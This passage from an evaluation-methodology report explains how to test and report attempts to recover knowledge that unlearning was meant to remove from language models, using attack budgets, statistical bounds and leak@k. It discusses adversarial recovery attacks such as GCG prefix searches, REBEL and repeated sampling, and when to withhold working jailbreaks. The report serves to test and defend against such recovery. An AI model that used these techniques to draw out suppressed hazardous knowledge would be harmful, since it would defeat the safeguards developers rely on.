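| Stopping rule | The first success, a fixed number of steps, or a score that no longer improves |
| Scoring rule | The answer format, the judge and its instructions, the threshold, and agreement with human markers |
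| Decoding settings | Temperature, top-p, maximum length, reasoning on or off, and answers per question |
| Uncertainty | The number of separate facts tested, confidence intervals, and the number of training runs |
| Attacks tried | Every attack and variant, including the failures |

The last row matters because reporting only some of the attacks can distort the result in either direction. Suppose a tester tries 20 independent attacks on a model with nothing to recover, and each has a 5% chance of looking like a success. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. A developer could also run 20 attacks and publish only the ones that failed. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide for outside evaluators from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, recommends recording every change to a test procedure, with the reason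 for it and its effect on the results.

Reporting only the number of steps can understate an attack's budget. The GCG search in *Deep Ignorance* ran for 20 steps, but with 256 candidates per step it could evaluate 5,120 strings. Naming the attack isn't enough either, because its success rate can depend on the schedule. Rybak and colleagues tested REBEL with three schedules that differed in the number of rounds and the number of prompts per round. Against the same SimNPO model, the attack succeeded on 42.0%, 47.5% and 51.0% of the same 200 questions.

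Feng and colleagues also recommend disclosing an "injection budget", a limit on how much information the attack itself may add. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, a 20-token string can carry about 300 bits. That is enough to encode the answers to 150 four-option questions, but not to all 800 lichen questions.

The scoring rule should come with examples of replies near the threshold and a list of questions that turned out to be faulty. One TOFU question asks whether an invented author is working on a new book, and the "correct" answer is that no information is publicly available. The model made up a title, and REBEL's judge counted this as a leak.

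Automated scores can't easily replace human checks. Gupta and colleagues used a judge whose scores correlated closely with ROUGE-L (0.924) across 1,280 replies. But a false answer worded like the true one can score well on both, so their agreement is weak evidence that either is accurate. The International Network recommends comparing automated scores with human judgments on a representative sample.

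A large number of replies can make a result look more precise than it is. Gupta and colleagues' success rate of 72.8% for NPO comes from 320 replies to only 40 questions, in eight styles each. The margin of error would be about 5 percentage points if the replies were independent, but it could be as wide as 14 points if the eight replies to a question tended to succeed or fail together.

*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, from the US standards agency NIST, warns that common ways of reporting benchmarks can confuse different notions of performance. A score on 100 questions is exact for those questions but only an estimate for similar ones. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's innovation department ISED, gives the example of a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly, with a 95% interval of 74% to 89%.

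### Separate results for each source of recovery

A single "recovery rate" combines knowledge from the weights, help with the answer format and facts supplied in the prompt. This table uses invented numbers to show how the developer of the lichen model could report them separately. The excess gain is the ablated model's gain over plain questions minus the filtered reference model's gain, and is given with a 95% interval.

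| Prompt | Intact | Ablated | Filtered reference | Excess gain, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain question | 70% | 30% | 29% | – |
| Five solved questions about mosses | 71% | 34% | 33% | 0 (−5 to 5) |
| Five solved questions about lichens | 72% | 36% | 34% | 1 (−4 to 6) |
| Optimized prefix, separate search for each model | 73% | 45% | 43% | 1 (−4 to 6) |
| Passage containing the answer | 94% | 88% | 89% | −2 (−7 to 3) |

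These numbers would support saying: "On 800 multiple-choice questions, solved examples and an optimized prefix did not raise the ablated model's score detectably more than they raised the score of a model never trained on lichens, though the ablated model could have gained up to about 6 points more. Both models could answer most questions from a supplied passage." Six points would be about 15% of the intact model's lead over the reference model on plain questions.

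Feng and colleagues recommend also reporting such results separately for each answer format. If the prefix helps the ablated model choose letters but not write answers, an average alone won't show readers the difference.

### Matching the wording to the evidence

Saying that a developer deleted a module describes the model file, but no finite set of attacks can establish that the capability is gone, because that claim covers every prompt anyone might write.

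| Finding | Wording it supports | Wording that goes too far |
|---|---|---|
| The attacks failed on the ablated model but worked on a model known to have the knowledge | "No recovery found under these attacks" | "The capability was removed" |
| The attack raised the ablated and reference models' scores equally | "The attack helped both models" | "The attack recovered forgotten knowledge" |
| The model answered from a passage in the prompt | "The model used supplied facts" | "The model recovered its knowledge" |
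| The ablated model gained clearly more than a well-matched, fully filtered one | "Some knowledge of the forget set probably survived" | "Users can regain the whole capability" |
| A search found a working prompt for 30% of questions | "The search succeeded on 30% of questions within this budget" | "The model gives the answer 30% of the time" |

When a search tries thousands of prompts and stops at the first success, that prompt may have drawn out the right answer by luck and may fail the next time. The tester should therefore run each successful prompt again, sampling new answers, and report how often it works.

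### What a failed attack rules out

Suppose a tester makes 300 independent attempts and none succeeds. If the true success rate is p, the probability of 300 failures is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives the upper end of a one-sided 95% interval:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099,

or about 1%. For other numbers of attempts, 3/n is a good approximation. The result "0 out of 300" is therefore compatible with a success rate of just under 1%.

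The bound applies only to the attack that the tester repeated. If all 300 attempts used the same few-shot prompt, the tester has learned nothing about an optimized prefix, which might work every time. The attempts also have to be independent. Ten rewordings of each of 30 facts make 300 prompts, but if the rewordings of a fact succeed or fail together, the effective sample size is 30 and the bound rises to about 10%.

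An optimized search violates the assumption even more. Each GCG step starts from the best string of the previous step, so 300 failed steps amount to one failed search, and the next step might succeed. To apply the formula, the tester would have to run 300 complete searches, each with its own random start and a different randomly drawn fact. Zero successes would then put the success rate below about 1%, but only for searches that use the same amount of compute. A longer search could succeed more often, as could one by an attacker who has read the paper and changed the method.

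A successful attempt to recover a capability is more conclusive than a failed one. Feng and colleagues make this point about tests based on compression. If a short prompt makes a model reproduce a passage it was supposed to forget, the removal has failed, but if the tester finds no such prompt, the removal may still have failed.

### Repeated answers to the same question

Language models normally choose each token at random according to its probability, so the same prompt can produce different answers. Many unlearning tests instead use greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Unlearning and Alignment for Large Language Models* (Scholten, Günnemann and Schwinn, 2024) found that such tests can wrongly indicate that unlearning succeeded, and proposed measures that describe the whole range of a model's outputs.

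If each answer independently has a probability p of revealing a fact, the probability that at least one of k answers does so is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

If each independent attempt succeeds with probability p = 0.02, the chance of at least one success in k = 100 attempts is about 87%. A tester who sees 300 failures and no successes still can't rule out a 1% success rate, which would give a user who asks 100 times a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. To show that this chance is below 5%, the tester would need about 5,800 independent attempts without a success.

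An average rate of 2% across questions doesn't always mean an 87% chance of recovering a fact in a hundred answers. If the model reveals 2% of the facts every time and never reveals the rest, a hundred answers per question uncover no more than one does. The tester therefore has to sample each question repeatedly and compute the chance of recovery for each one before averaging.

Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *Leak@k*, turned this into a measure. For each question, leak@k is the expected score of the most revealing of k answers. When every answer counts as either a leak or not, the tester can draw n answers, count the c leaks and estimate

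leak@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers from n. The fraction is the probability that a random selection of k answers contains no leak. With 4 leaks in 200 answers, the estimate for k = 10 is 18.7%. This is more stable than drawing ten answers once and looking for a leak, because it uses all 200.

The researchers tested a small Llama model on TOFU and counted an answer as a leak if another model judged that it implied the correct answer. The "retrained" model was never trained on the forget set. BLUR-NPO is a variant of NPO. RULE is the researchers' own method, which repeatedly samples the model's answers during unlearning and trains against the ones that leak.

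| Model | 1 answer | 8 answers | 128 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.288 | 0.635 | 0.886 |
| Retrained | 0.169 | 0.380 | 0.622 |
| NPO | 0.206 | 0.476 | 0.745 |
| BLUR-NPO | 0.109 | 0.307 | 0.552 |
| RULE | 0.001 | 0.006 | 0.041 |

The retrained model never learned the answers, but for 62% of the questions, at least one of its 128 answers was correct. NPO's score of 0.745 is only 0.12 above that level, so it is less alarming than it looks by itself. BLUR-NPO stays below the retrained model throughout, so its rising score is not evidence that knowledge survived. RULE gives the correct answer far less often than the retrained model. It may have learned to avoid those answers, which would be suppression rather than ignorance.

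Another of their examples shows how guesses can be mistaken for leaks. One question about a news article was which number would replace bus route 666 to the Polish town of Hel. The retrained model gave the correct number, 669, in at least one of 64 answers, presumably because a number close to 666 is a natural guess.

The measure also finds the most revealing answer by comparing each one with the correct answer, which a real user may not have. Someone who receives 128 different answers has learned little if they can't tell which is right. In its tests of jailbreaks, *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) uses one scorer to pick the best reply and another to decide whether it succeeds. A recovery test could also separate these steps by letting the attacker submit only one of the k answers.

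Decoding settings can change the result as much as k does. Top-p limits each choice to the smallest set of most probable tokens whose probabilities total at least p. On TOFU, Reisizadeh and colleagues found that leakage hardly grew with more answers when top-p was 0.2, even at a temperature of 1, but did grow when top-p was 1, even at a temperature of 0.2.

### Curves over budget

A single score can hide which method does better under which conditions. In REBEL's tests on TOFU, an attacker who sampled repeatedly without refining the prompt recovered a forgotten answer for these shares of questions.

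| Method | Plain question | 10 answers | 100 answers | 500 answers | 1,000 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | 4.75% | 7.25% | 14.75% | 17.75% | 18.75% |
| SimNPO | 2.00% | 18.50% | 34.50% | 41.25% | 45.25% |

SimNPO looks safer than NPO on a plain question, but with ten answers it already leaks more than twice as often. A paper that reported only one column could recommend either method, depending on which column it chose.

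Chouldechova and colleagues compare such mismatches to a medical trial that measures survival at two years for a new treatment but at three years for the old one. They argue that success rates are comparable only if each test accurately measures the same quantity, with the same kind of attacker and the same definition of success. A success rate based on the best of 100 attempts is a different quantity from one based on a single attempt, even if two papers call both the "attack success rate".

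The plot for a recovery test should show both the ablated and reference models, with the budget on the horizontal axis. If the lines rise in parallel, more attempts are probably just producing more lucky guesses. If the ablated model starts improving faster than the reference model after 1,000 queries, a test that stopped at 100 would have missed the difference. Optimized attacks need a separate curve because a gradient step and a query take different amounts of compute and require different access to the model.

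A flat curve is not always a good result, because the model may have stopped answering questions on the subject. On WMDP's biology questions, the NPO model's accuracy stayed at 26% however many answers Reisizadeh and colleagues drew. When they added the option "Sorry, I don't know the answer", the model chose it more than 90% of the time, and in free text it wrote gibberish, so the test had mostly measured its failure to answer.

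### Existing reporting standards

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed standard for reporting tests of dangerous capabilities. It is meant for the reports that companies publish with new models. Its 28 criteria fall into six groups, which range from the threat that a test concerns to the interpretation of its results. A report earns full, half or no credit on each criterion.

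STREAM's most useful rule for recovery tests is that developers should state which scores would count as strong evidence that a capability is present or absent, and whether they chose those scores before running the test. The lichen developer could state beforehand that an excess gain will count as recovery if its interval lies wholly above zero, and that the test will count as a pass only if the interval's upper end is below 3 points. By that rule, the invented results above would show neither recovery nor a pass, so the developer could not call them a success. Under STREAM, developers should also report what evidence would overturn their overall conclusion and whether anyone involved disagreed with it.

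But STREAM measures only the quality of reporting, so a full account of a poor test can score well. It covers benchmarks on chemical and biological risks, and McCaslin and colleagues caution that it is not sufficient for adversarial testing. The 2026 guidance leaves much the same gap. The International Network's document explicitly excludes adversarial tests of safeguards, and the draft that accompanies NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* covers automated benchmarks. Testers can follow these standards when reporting thresholds and uncertainty, but they have to add the attack budget, the stopping rule and the list of failed attacks themselves.

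### Publishing the attacks

Publishing attacks and the model's replies lets others find mistakes. Readers could see from REBEL's published trace that a prompt counted as successful already contained the answer, and from the ten replies Gupta and colleagues published how much their leakage rate depends on the threshold. A success rate alone would have exposed neither problem. Others can also improve a weak attack, as Łucki and colleagues did when they adapted GCG to RMU. Publishing this material matters most for claims of safety, because a null result is weak evidence if the attack was weak.

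The case for withholding details is strongest when an attack works and the subject is dangerous. ISED warns that publishing a jailbreak test in full would show the public how to carry out the attack. Optimized strings often work on other models too, and if a model's weights are public, the developer can't fix the flaw in copies people have already downloaded. Test questions published online can also end up in the training data of later models, including the filtered models that testers need as references.

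Harmless proxies avoid most of this conflict. A developer can publish the lichen test in full, then run the same code on virology and publish only the scores and a general description. Others can use the lichen test to check that the method works and the scoring is sound, but they can't be sure the method works equally well on virology, where the knowledge may be easier to infer from permitted text or harder for the filter to catch.

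ISED distinguishes three audiences for the hazardous part: the public, trusted bodies such as government institutes, and the model's developer, who may need the working attack to fix the flaw. STREAM allows a company to omit sensitive details without losing credit if it gives them to an independent party and includes that party's statement in the report. For a recovery test, the independent party should state whether it saw every attack, including the failures, and whether it ran any itself. If it read only the developer's summary, it can't vouch that the attacks were strong enough for their failure to be very informative.
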